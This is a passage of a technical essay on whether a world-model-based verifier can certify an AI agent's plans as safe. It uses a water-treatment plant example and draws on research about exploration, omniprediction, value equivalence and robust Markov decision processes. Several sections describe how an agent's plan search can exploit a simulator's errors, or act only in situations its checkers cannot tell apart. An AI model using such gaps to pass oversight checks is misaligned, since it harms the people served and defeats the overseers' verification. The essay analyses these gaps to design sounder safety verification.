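European law similarly distinguishes particular uses from general ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. An AI system meant as a safety component in the supply of water generally counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These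 rules assume that a person or company decides to change the purpose, but when the plant's agent reroutes the water, it changes what the simulator is used for without anybody having decided that.

The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so such a model has no single intended purpose to assess. Providers of the most capable models must instead assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. Lawmakers focused on harms where there were too many uses to list, but they don't require anyone to show that the model is adequate for a purpose.

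### Fixing the harm

The engineers could do the same, and there is a good argument that the agent would then vary only the inputs and not the purpose. The verifier always computes ψ(π, *m*), and the specification ψ stays fixed when the policy π changes. However inventive the agent is, the verifier only has to compute how likely a plan is to make the water unsafe. Parker's storm surge model has a purpose of the same form, which is to predict whether the water will pass a danger level in storms that nobody has seen yet.

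Specifying the harm in advance also means the world model can leave more out. The plant's simulator can ignore the price of electricity and the noise of the pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even the predictions a world model makes need not always be precise.

But one harm can still lead to a huge number of different questions. As an artificially simple case, suppose that opening an old valve leaves the pipes in one of 100 conditions. In each condition, the agent can either take a shortcut, which makes the water unsafe, or follow the standard procedure, which keeps it safe. A policy determines in which conditions the agent takes the shortcut, so its risk is the total probability of those conditions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 10³⁰, and the risk of each depends on the probability of a different set of conditions.

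*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a method that builds a model from existing data needs more data to evaluate every policy accurately at once than to evaluate only the policies that look close to the best in the model. The data requirement gains an extra factor of the number of states, where a state is one complete situation that the system can be in.

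The exception could help the verifier. If "best" means safest and some plan has almost no predicted risk, a strict verifier will approve only plans that look close to the best, so the extra factor may not apply to them. The data must still include every relevant combination of state and action, and the plant's old logs don't.

The engineers must also decide how broadly to define the harm. Suppose the specification covers only chlorine and by-products at the outlet. The agent's plan could meet that specification and still empty a tank of chemicals into the river or make the water corrode lead pipes on its way to people's taps. The engineers could add these harms to the specification, but the simulator would then have to model the river and the pipes.

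A broad purpose could be to ensure that nobody comes to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications become harder to write as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts, so the specification would require a very detailed world model.

A fixed harm therefore gives the engineers a clear purpose, but not necessarily a manageable one. If they define the harm narrowly, the agent can cause harms they left out. If they define it broadly, the simulator can ignore much less of the world. (Whether covering everything the agent can do would require complete accuracy is a further question.)

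### How strong is the world model?

Since the engineers can't test every plan, they need other reasons to trust the simulator's answers. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if developers managed to build them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
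| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Although the levels describe the grounds for trusting a model rather than the range of questions it can answer, better grounds can justify trusting it on a wider range. A network trained on the plant's logs would be at level 1, and its record on the usual route is weak evidence of how it would perform on the bypass. If chemists have audited the simulator's equation for chlorine decay, they may be able to say that it applies to any pipe of a certain material, including those on routes the agent hasn't yet proposed.

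Level 4 would presumably cover the most, since the laws of physics are the same whatever the agent plans. Even at that level, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification forbid moving the system outside the conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. They also point out that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells. A perfect physical model could predict how much of a new chemical reaches the taps without showing whether the water is safe to drink.

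Level 5 avoids the problem by limiting what the guarantee covers. Engineers could prove that the control software never orders a dose above 3 milligrams per litre, whatever the world is like. This proof would cover only the software's output, so without a world model they could not use it to draw conclusions about the water.

One system can mix levels. Engineers might formally verify the valve software, have chemists audit the model of the water, and allow for a set of possible operator behaviours instead of predicting one. The verdict on a plan is then only as trustworthy as the weakest part it depends on.

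### Certifying for any goal

The broadest purposes come from theorists, who can define a class of questions without naming tasks or harms. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that explores an environment before anyone tells it what to achieve. The environment has S states and A actions, and each run lasts H steps. The learner first tries actions and records the results. After that, someone, possibly an adversary, chooses a reward function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each state and action at each step. The learner must then find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, without collecting more data.

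A harm can take the place of a reward. If the first unsafe reading scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a policy's expected total is the probability that the water becomes unsafe. (The state has to record whether an unsafe reading has already occurred.)

Ignoring H and logarithmic factors, the learner needs about S²A/ε² runs to prepare for any goal, compared with SA/ε² for a single goal known beforehand. With 1,000 states, allowing any goal to be set later therefore requires roughly 1,000 times as much data. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this extra factor if it must work for every reward function. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) established that the required number of runs is S²AH³/ε², up to logarithms, when the environment can behave differently at each step. Earlier methods already achieve this.

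With this much data, the learner can build a model that, with high probability, predicts the expected total reward to within ε for every reward function and every policy at once. The guarantee holds even if someone picks the goals after seeing the data. An agent could search through every possible plan for the one that looks safest, and that plan's predicted risk would still be off by at most ε. This directly addresses the optimizer's curse, and it is the best evidence that a world model can be adequate for a purpose that leaves both goals and plans open.

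The learner first finds policies that reach each state as often as possible, then collects data with a random mixture of these policies. It can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, because they contribute little to any total reward. With 1,000 states, 50 steps and ε at 0.01, it can neglect a state if no policy reaches it at a given step with a probability above two in a billion.

### A long list of goals fixed beforehand

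Much less data is enough if there are finitely many goals and nobody chooses them based on the data. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) gives a method that finds good policies for N goals with about log(N)·SA/ε² runs, again leaving aside H. Going from a thousand goals to a million only doubles log N. Ridel and Cohen likewise reduce the data needed by a factor of S when the reward comes from a class that is fixed in advance and not too large.

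To illustrate the difference, suppose the engineers open the old valve 10,000 times and count how often each of the 100 conditions occurs, and that all of them are in fact equally likely.

- For one set of 50 conditions chosen beforehand, the estimated probability is off by about 0.4 percentage points on average.
- For a thousand such sets chosen beforehand, the largest error is at most about 2 points on average.
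- For the worst set of all, it is about 4 points. This set consists of the conditions that happened to occur less often than they should have.

To reduce that last error to 0.4 points, the engineers would have to open the valve a million times, or 100 times as often. The factor of 100 is the number of conditions. One would expect the same factor from the logarithm, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 100. The two results are thus closely related, and allowing "any goal" is roughly the same as allowing an exponentially long list of goals.

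The condition that nobody uses the data to choose the goals is essential. Someone who looks at the counts first can pick the worst set, and then even a list of one goal has an error of 4 points. An agent that searches the simulator for low predicted risk does much the same thing, because the engineers built the simulator from the counts.

The logarithmic result therefore helps a learner more than it helps the verifier. A regulator could list a thousand harms in advance, and the data would let a learner find a good policy for each. But the verifier has to judge whichever policy the agent submits. The valve example has only one harm, and the agent can still choose among 10³⁰ policies after the data are collected.

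Zhang and colleagues' setting is harder than Jin's in another way. Jin's learner is given the reward function itself, while Zhang's gets only sample rewards for the steps it recorded, as if the plant had kept a bottle of water from every hour and later tested the bottles for one pollutant after another. Each new pollutant brings its own measurement errors, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of goals.

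### What "any goal" leaves out

These guarantees apply to any goal, but only within a fixed list of states and actions. They don't cover a chemical that nobody put on the list, however much data the engineers collect. The list also gets long quickly. If the plant's state consists of 20 quantities with ten levels each, there are 10²⁰ states, and the formula squares that number. Engineers would have to assume some structure, for example, that chlorine decay doesn't depend on most of the other quantities.

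Even a reward function can't express every safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that rewards typically can't capture counterfactual queries. A rule against *causing* a breach in an hour that would otherwise have had no breach depends on such a query, so a model certified for every reward function might still be inadequate for that rule.

The learner must also be free to explore, even in ways that no careful operator would. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) shows that a learner can, with high probability, keep to a safety limit in every run while exploring, and that someone can set a new goal and a new safety limit afterwards. This is useful for the plant if the engineers can state in advance a limit that makes the exploration itself acceptable.

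If they have only old logs, the problem of overlap returns. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) contrasts exploration, where the learner must gather data to build up coverage, with learning from existing records, where it has only the coverage that the earlier policy provided.

### One prediction for people with different priorities

Another line of research fixes the outcome to predict but lets people disagree about the costs of errors. Suppose the simulator gives a plan a 4 percent risk of a breach, and blocking the plan would waste one unit of money. Two managers can use this same prediction even if they disagree about how much a breach would cost. One who thinks it would cost ten units should approve the plan, since the expected cost is 0.4 units, while one who thinks it would cost fifty should block it, since the expected cost is 2.

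This works perfectly if the predictions are the true probabilities, but nobody can learn those from data in general. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, ask for less. They begin with a class of loss functions, each of which describes how costly different mistakes are, and a class of simple decision rules. A predictor is an *omnipredictor* for the two classes if, for every loss function in the class, some simple adjustment of its predictions satisfies:

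expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best rule in the class + ε

The adjustment depends on the loss function but requires no new data. In one of their examples, the same estimate of whether someone has an infectious disease could inform decisions about whether to go for a walk and whether to go to work in a nursing home, where a mistake is far more serious.

Gopalan and colleagues build such predictors through *multicalibration*. A predictor is calibrated if about 4 percent of the cases to which it gives a 4 percent risk turn out badly. It is multicalibrated if this is also true within each of many groups chosen beforehand. They prove that multicalibration is enough for a large family of loss functions, those that are convex and don't change too abruptly. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes the later search for methods that need less data and cover more kinds of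 loss.

The guarantee can fail outside the chosen classes. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration is not always enough for losses that aren't convex, or for rules that apply a cut-off to the original rules. For example, a predictor might do as well as every rule in which caution rises steadily with the dose, but still do worse than the rule "block anything above 2.5 milligrams".

*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that no forecaster making predictions one after another can do well on every loss function that rewards honest probabilities, if those functions may jump at a threshold. The proof depends on choosing the loss function after the outcomes are known, so that one of the rules the forecaster is compared with has no loss, while the forecaster's total loss grows in proportion to the number of predictions.

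Research on omnipredictors normally covers settings where predictions don't affect outcomes, but an agent's actions do. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) extends omnipredictors to decisions that influence outcomes, such as giving extra help to a student who may not graduate. The predictor takes the decision as an input, as a world model does, and the same predictor can serve people who want opposite outcomes. The method requires no assumptions about how decisions affect outcomes, and the amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of loss functions and the number of decision rules.

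In return, they require data with randomly assigned decisions and a population that the decisions don't change. The plant could perhaps meet the first requirement for small changes in dose, but it can't meet the second over a long plan, because today's dose affects the water in the tanks tomorrow.

### Passing every test in a class

Instead of asking whether a model serves every goal in a class, one can ask whether it passes every test in a class. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome that is either real or drawn at random using the program's prediction. The program passes if, for every test A in a chosen class,

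|Pr(A accepts | real outcomes) − Pr(A accepts | simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

The tests are more demanding when the board has more access to the program. The board may see only the files and outcomes, or also the program's predictions for those patients. It may also be able to run the program on patients of its own choosing, or read the code. At the first two levels, Dwork and colleagues can build a passing program whose size is proportional to the size of the tests divided by ε². They can also build one that passes when the board can run the program q times per test, but it is much larger, because its size includes a factor of q raised to a power that grows with 1/ε².

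A program can pass every test in the class and still be wrong about every case. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, half of the people will certainly have an outcome and the other half certainly won't, but no efficient computation can tell the groups apart. A program that gives everyone a 50 percent chance of the outcome passes every efficient test, although each prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

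If a medical board can't tell the groups apart either, this prediction is as good as any it could use. At the plant, whether the prediction is good enough depends on what the agent can compute. Suppose the engineers' tests can't distinguish the hours when a plan is dangerous from the hours when it is safe, and the simulator correctly gives an average risk of 1 percent. If a more capable agent can tell the hours apart and acts only in some of them, the true risk of its plan could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, while the simulator's estimate would still be 1 percent.

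## Does covering every reachable action require a fully correct model?

The more an agent can do at the plant, the more the simulator has to predict, and it can seem that a simulator for an open-ended agent must be right about everything. Call an action *reachable* if the agent could take it from some situation it could bring about. The argument then goes:

1. The agent may take any reachable action.
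2. Each reachable action raises a query that the verifier must put to the world model.
3. A certificate must cover every query that the verifier may put.
4. A model that answers all these queries correctly is right about every outcome of every action in every situation it represents.

If so, only a *globally correct* model, one that is right about everything in premise 4, could be certified. Calling a model adequate "for a purpose" would then mean only that it is correct.

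Engineers can resist premise 1 by restricting the agent, but the argument depends mostly on premise 4. The agent can vary the situation and the action in a query, but the safety specification fixes the outcome. Anyone defending premise 4 must therefore explain why a model that is right about one outcome of every action must also be right about all the others.

### Four possible next states

Suppose the agent sends the water through the bypass. An hour later, the plant is in one of four states, and the simulator is wrong about most of their probabilities:

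| | Normal | Cloudy but safe | Pump stopped, water safe | Water unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 92% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Simulator | 80% | 0% | 18% | 2% |

The four probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so only three of them are free. Asking how likely the water is to be unsafe determines one, which the simulator gets right. Asking about a pump stopping and about cloudy water determines the other two, and the normal state gets whatever is left. A simulator that answers all three questions correctly is therefore right about everything in the table. The questions must be independent. Asking how likely the water is to be safe, for example, would add nothing, because the answer follows from how likely it is to be unsafe.

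Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, develop a general theory of this kind of counting. They start from a standard step in planning, the *Bellman update*. It takes a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, and it computes a new number for each state s:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ·v(s′)]

Here the policy picks the action a, r is the immediate reward, the model supplies the next state s′, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. If one of the functions, v, is 1 for unsafe water and 0 for everything else, value equivalent models with the same rewards must give the same chance of unsafe water at the next step.

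Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that are equivalent to the real world. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model is left once all policies and all functions are included. This result is the formal version of the argument above, but it also shows a gap in that argument. If an agent may take any action, the certificate must cover all policies, but not necessarily all functions. The functions are the questions about what comes next, and a specification with a single harm includes only one.

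A complete model of a plant with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 4,995,000 free probabilities. Asking the harm question about every action in every state fixes at most 5,000 of them. Premise 4 is therefore false for predictions one step ahead.

Grimm and colleagues meant their theory as a defence of incomplete models. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planning needs. In their experiments on small control tasks, models trained this way led to better policies than models trained to match every transition, especially when the models had to be simple.

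### Getting only the totals right

A verifier usually has to judge a whole plan. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a version of the value equivalence principle that fits this better. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the correct expected total reward for each policy from each starting state. If harm replaces reward, as before, and there is no discounting, this total is the plan's probability of harm.

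"Proper Value Equivalence" (2021) proves that several models can satisfy its definition even when the definition covers all policies. The 2020 definition may require a model to give correct updates for functions unrelated to any policy's total reward. The 2021 definition drops those functions and tests only the total rewards.

Their main example is a state with two parts, x and y, where no covered policy's total depends on y. For instance, y might be the background of an image. A model can then predict the same y forever and still get every total right. They also trained a model of a small grid of rooms. Its simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real rooms don't allow, but these errors balanced out in the totals.

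However, a model can be right for the policies it covers and wrong for others. Grimm and colleagues show that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, trains its model in roughly this way for a single policy, the one it is currently using. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that the model is poor at evaluating policies it wasn't trained on. MuZero still works partly because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate, but an open-ended agent may not favour those actions.

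A model can be right about every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state, and still be wrong about a policy that chooses at random. Grimm and colleagues construct an example with three states, where the random policy can go back and forth between two of them in a way that no deterministic policy can.

It also matters whether the specification limits an average. Two simulators might both predict that a plan leads to an average of one hour of unsafe water a month, even though one predicts an hour every month and the other a whole day every two years. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that properly value-equivalent models are not enough for planning that accounts for this kind of risk. They offer a stronger definition of equivalence that works for any measure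 of risk but is intractable, and a practical one that requires choosing the measures in advance.

### How later steps bring details back

In the bypass example, the simulator was right about the chance of unsafe water after one hour. Suppose the agent now plans a second hour, in which waiting adds no further risk, raising the dose makes cloudy water unsafe 40 percent of the time, and raising the flow when a pump has stopped makes the water unsafe 50 percent of the time.

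| Plan for the second hour | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2% | 2% |
| Raise the dose | 4% | 2% |
| Raise the flow | 2.5% | 11% |

If the specification allows a risk of 3 percent, the verifier will wrongly approve the higher dose and wrongly block the higher flow. The specification still names only one harm, but each plan requires the model to answer another independent question about the first hour. The simulator needs all three free probabilities to get the risks of all three plans right for the right reasons.

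A short proof shows how general this is. Take any state that the agent can recognise when it gets there, and suppose that it can continue from there in two ways whose risks differ by Δ. Compare two plans that are identical except for how the agent continues from that state. Their risks differ by

P(state) × Δ

The certificate also covers plans that start from this state, so the model must have Δ right. If it also gives the correct risk for both plans, it must have P(state) right. The same reasoning applies to every state of this kind, and to every action that might lead there. The old valve is an extreme case, since a model that was right about every policy had to have the correct probabilities for all 100 pipe conditions.

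This applies even to details that have no physical connection with the harm. The price of electricity doesn't affect the chemistry of the water, but an agent that wants to save money may use the bypass whenever the price is high. The risk of that plan depends on how often the price is high, so the verifier must either predict the price or assume the worst about it.

Proper value equivalence therefore leaves less room for false models than it first seems. In the example with x and y, no covered policy may use y in a way that changes its total. A proof in the 2021 paper compares a world that moves around a ring of states with a model in which nothing moves, but this world has only one action, so an agent has no choices to make. The model with the diagonal moves came from training, which matches totals only approximately, and this may explain why it was so wrong about the rooms.

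A model that covers every reachable action can still be partly wrong if the agent's choices make too little difference. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the expected totals of all policies that agree on certain states form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If this shape has no width in some direction, the model's probabilities can be wrong in that direction without affecting any policy's total.

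Longer plans tend to reduce how much the model can leave out. If a plan lasts a day, the simulator may be able to ignore slightly corrosive water. Over a year, the water may corrode lead pipes, and the agent's actions in the meantime can lessen or worsen the damage.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems about agents also seem to support the argument. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision after someone has changed its environment. The agent knows what the change was and must choose almost as well as possible without retraining. The changes include fixing any variable at a value, shifting it, and random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent can do this for every such change, its choices determine a causal model of everything that influences its goal.

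An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose the agent must guess whether the inlet water is dirty without seeing it, and gains equally from either correct guess. Engineers tell it that someone will make the water dirty with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent switches its guess from "clean" to "dirty" when q reaches 37.5 percent, the water must normally be dirty 20 percent of the time, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The full proof uses many such switching points to work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

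The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that influence the goal. The plant doesn't meet the second assumption because the dose changes the water, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average.

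If the agent's expected payoff is within δ of the best possible, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a slightly inaccurate causal model is enough to choose almost as well as possible.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do affect the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

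√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, engineers ask the agent to operate a valve 100 times and aim for one of two outcomes: the valve sticks at most k times, or it sticks more than k times. The agent has to commit to one outcome with its first action. A perfect agent picks the more likely one, so if it switches to "at most k" when k reaches 6, the valve sticks about 6 percent of the time.

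Richens and colleagues also prove that no part of a world model can be recovered from an agent that achieves immediate goals perfectly but cannot achieve longer ones. As with the verifier, planning several steps ahead creates the need for a detailed model.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes a limit on average failure rather than on failure at every goal. In a simulated world with 20 states, Richens and colleagues had already recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that completely failed at some goals.

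### Does a checker need the same knowledge?

These theorems assume that an agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, but a verifier has only one task. Nayebi points out that no such theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference. A single goal may require very little information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that the best policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about a world with n states and m actions. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits, whereas a complete model has almost 4 million free probabilities.

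The theorems also allow an agent to be ignorant of rare events, which safety checks are often meant to catch. Suppose an agent handles goals with 101 sub-goals at a failure rate δ of 10 percent. For a transition with a true probability of 1 percent, the error could be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may act as though the transition never happens. Reducing the maximum error to 0.1 points would require goals with about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents and using them to make those agents safer. That may work for common events, but the theorem gives little assurance about rare harms.

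A verifier that had to give the right verdict on every plan would need to be almost as well informed as these agents. Engineers could add a known chance of harm to a plan and increase it until the verdict changed from "approve" to "block". If the limit were 3 percent and the verdict changed at 1 percent, the plan's own risk would be about 2 percent. If the verdicts were always right, engineers could find the risk of every plan below the limit this way, then work out the probabilities by comparing plans that differ in only one state.

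But a verifier that blocks every plan needs no world model and never lets a harmful plan through, whereas an agent that attempts nothing fails the theorems' test of competence. A verifier needs an accurate model only if it must also let useful plans through, and the engineers can decide how much usefulness to give up.

### Cautious errors and small errors

For safety alone, a model only has to predict a risk for each plan that is at least as high as the true risk. Many false models do this, so certifying caution doesn't require a correct model, but the certificate still has to cover every plan.

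An error that is cautious for one plan may be reckless for another. The simulator of the bypass gives too much probability to a stopped pump, which makes it overestimate the risk of raising the flow. That probability has to come from somewhere, and because some of it comes from cloudy water, the simulator underestimates the risk of raising the dose. Taking it all from the normal state would be cautious for all three plans, but not for a fourth plan that is most dangerous when everything is normal. (Engineers can avoid this by using a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one.)

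Allowing small errors in both directions also helps. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses an approximate form of value equivalence for this reason. At the plant, suppose the model's risk for any plan may be off by as much as τ. In the proof above, both plans' risks may then be off by τ, and so may the risks of both ways to continue. The model's error about P(state) can be at most

4τ / Δ

Let τ be 0.1 percentage points. If the agent can choose between certain harm and complete safety in that state, Δ is 1 and the model must estimate the state's probability to within 0.4 points. If the agent's choice changes the risk by only 1 point, an error of up to 40 points may be acceptable. The model can therefore be less accurate about a state's probability when the agent's choice there has little effect on the risk.

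For a 5,000-step plan, the simulation lemma guarantees a total error within 1 point only if the error per step is at most 0.0002 points, a hundredth of the limit for a 50-step plan. The longer plan doesn't always need such precision, since errors may cancel out, but the engineers would need a reason to expect that.

### Merging states that behave alike

Engineers can also simplify a model by merging *bisimilar* states. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. If the plant has two identical pumps that take turns, the simulator may not need to represent which one is running.

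*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls this definition too stringent. If one pump wears out even slightly faster, the two states are no longer bisimilar. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) adds that tiny changes in the probabilities can produce completely different groups, which is awkward when engineers have to estimate the probabilities from data.

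Researchers therefore measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, proves that the best achievable total reward changes continuously with this distance, so nearby states have similar best totals. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes how to merge all states within a chosen distance while still bounding the error. If harm replaces reward, the best total becomes the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause, which is useful to a cautious verifier.

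But the merged model can't predict the risk of a plan that treats merged states differently. If the agent raises the dose only when the second pump is running, the risk depends on how often that pump runs, which the simulator no longer represents. The engineers could require plans to ignore which pump is on, or have the verifier assume that the more dangerous pump is on.

Many of these guarantees also rely on discounting, which can hide late harms. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, harm three weeks from now counts for less than 1 percent of the same harm today. Discounting may be reasonable for rewards, but few people would want a safety specification to discount poisoned water this way. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives error bounds for merging states without a discount, both for finite totals and for long-run behaviour. These bounds can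 justify merging states over long plans, provided the states remain close when late consequences count in full.

### When the argument holds

Premise 4 is true if the certificate requires exact risks for every plan, the agent can tell all the model's states apart, and the agent can continue from each state in ways that differ in risk. (States in which the harm has already happened are an exception, but the engineers can merge them.) An adequate model must then be globally correct, even though the specification covers only one harm.

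A more capable agent comes closer to meeting the conditions about what it can see and do, because new sensors let it distinguish more states and new tools give it more ways to act on the differences. A simulator that is adequate for an agent adjusting the dose once a day could become inadequate if that agent gained access to electricity prices and the valve controls, even if the pipes, the water and the specification stayed the same.

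By contrast, the engineers can choose whether to require exact risks. If they accept cautious answers, the simulator can be wrong about many things and still be adequate, though some safe plans will be blocked.

Global correctness also wouldn't guarantee adequacy. A globally correct simulator could still lack a variable for a new chemical. Nayebi also notes that exact transition probabilities generally don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions, and a rule against *causing* a breach depends on those answers.

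## Can a deliberately pessimistic model give safe answers?

If the verifier only needs cautious answers, the engineers don't have to find the true probabilities. They can give the simulator a range for each probability and have the verifier judge every plan by the worst case within those ranges. A set of ranges meant to contain the plant's true behaviour is called a *conservative envelope*. Just raising the simulator's risks could be unsafe, because a change that overstates the risk of one plan may understate the risk of another.

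### Why containment is enough

A model is an *over-approximation* of a system if it allows everything the system can do, and possibly more. So if the model allows no harmful course of events under a plan, none can happen in the real system. If the model does allow one, the plan may still be safe, because the real system may not be able to behave that way.

For each situation s and action a, a probabilistic model has a set U(s, a) of distributions over what comes next. The condition is that this set contains the true distribution P* wherever the plan may lead. For models that use intervals, *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) states this condition as every true transition probability lying within its interval.

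Let V_h(s) be the worst-case probability of harm over the next h steps, where a is the action the plan takes in s:

V_h(s) = max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V_{h−1}(s′)

Suppose V_{h−1} is never below the true risk over h − 1 steps. Then:

true risk over h steps ≤ Σ P*(s′) · V_{h−1}(s′) ≤ V_h(s)

The second inequality holds because P* is one of the distributions in the maximum. With no steps left, the worst-case risk equals the true risk, so by induction the bound holds for plans of any length.

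In the earlier bypass example, suppose the engineers know only that after an hour the plant has an 84–96 percent chance of being normal, a 2–10 percent chance of being cloudy but safe, a 0.5–5 percent chance of being safe with a stopped pump, and a 1–3 percent chance of being unsafe.

| Plan for the second hour | True risk | Earlier simulator | Worst case within the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2% | 2% | 3% |
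| Raise the dose | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Raise the flow | 2.5% | 11% | 5.5% |

The worst cases for the higher dose and the higher flow both put unsafe water at 3 percent. The one for the dose also puts cloudy water at 10 percent, and the one for the flow puts a stopped pump at 5 percent. No single distribution within the ranges can have all three of these probabilities, because that would leave only 82 percent for the normal state, which has a minimum of 84. Each plan therefore needs its own worst case. With a limit of 3 percent, the verifier now correctly blocks the higher dose, which the earlier simulator let through. It still blocks the higher flow, even though that plan is safe enough.

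### Ranges of probabilities

Researchers call this kind of model a *robust Markov decision process*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the theory, much of which goes back to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui. When the model gives a range for each probability, a computer can find the worst case quickly. It gives every possible next situation its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous situation and raising each to its upper limit before moving to the next.

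The true probabilities may even change from hour to hour, as long as they stay within their ranges. Iyengar showed that allowing for such changes doesn't make the worst case any worse in the standard setting, where each situation and action has its own separate range. (This can fail when the agent sees only part of the situation.)

Separate ranges add some needless caution. Suppose chlorine decays at the same unknown rate in all the plant's steel pipes. With a separate range for each pipe, the worst case may combine fast decay in one with slow decay in the next, which can't happen. The bound is still valid but higher than it needs to be. The engineers could require a single rate throughout, but Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a plan is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for large models.

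Ranges can also make it safe to merge situations. If one pump fails in 1 percent of hours and a second pump in 3 percent, a simulator that doesn't represent which pump is running can use a range of 1–3 percent. That range includes the true failure rate even under a plan that raises the dose only when the less reliable pump is on.

The ranges themselves often come from data. If engineers observe an action n times in the same situation, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true probability of a given result is within

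√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed frequency, except with probability δ. With 1,000 observations and δ at 5 percent, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. For a plant with 1,000 situations and 5 actions, there are 5 million such probabilities. To be 95 percent sure that all their ranges are right at once, the engineers need a margin of 9.8 points, only a little more than double.

A bigger problem is that the ranges need 1,000 observations for every action in every situation. An action nobody has tried gets a range of 0 to 100 percent. The observations must also come from deliberate trials, because records of what operators chose to do support only the much wider assumption-free bounds.

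### Hypotheses that leave most things open

A robust decision process does not fix the probabilities, but it still lists every situation the plant can be in. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave far more unspecified.

In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over everything one might observe. The usual guarantees require the true environment to have a nonzero prior probability, an assumption that *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls *realizability*. This assumption is hard to meet for an agent that is part of the world, because the agent would need a full description of something larger than itself.

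An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. It can specify one regularity, such as "the outlet never has more chlorine than the highest dose", and include every distribution compatible with it. This hypothesis can be true even though it doesn't constrain electricity prices or pump failures. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case across the set.

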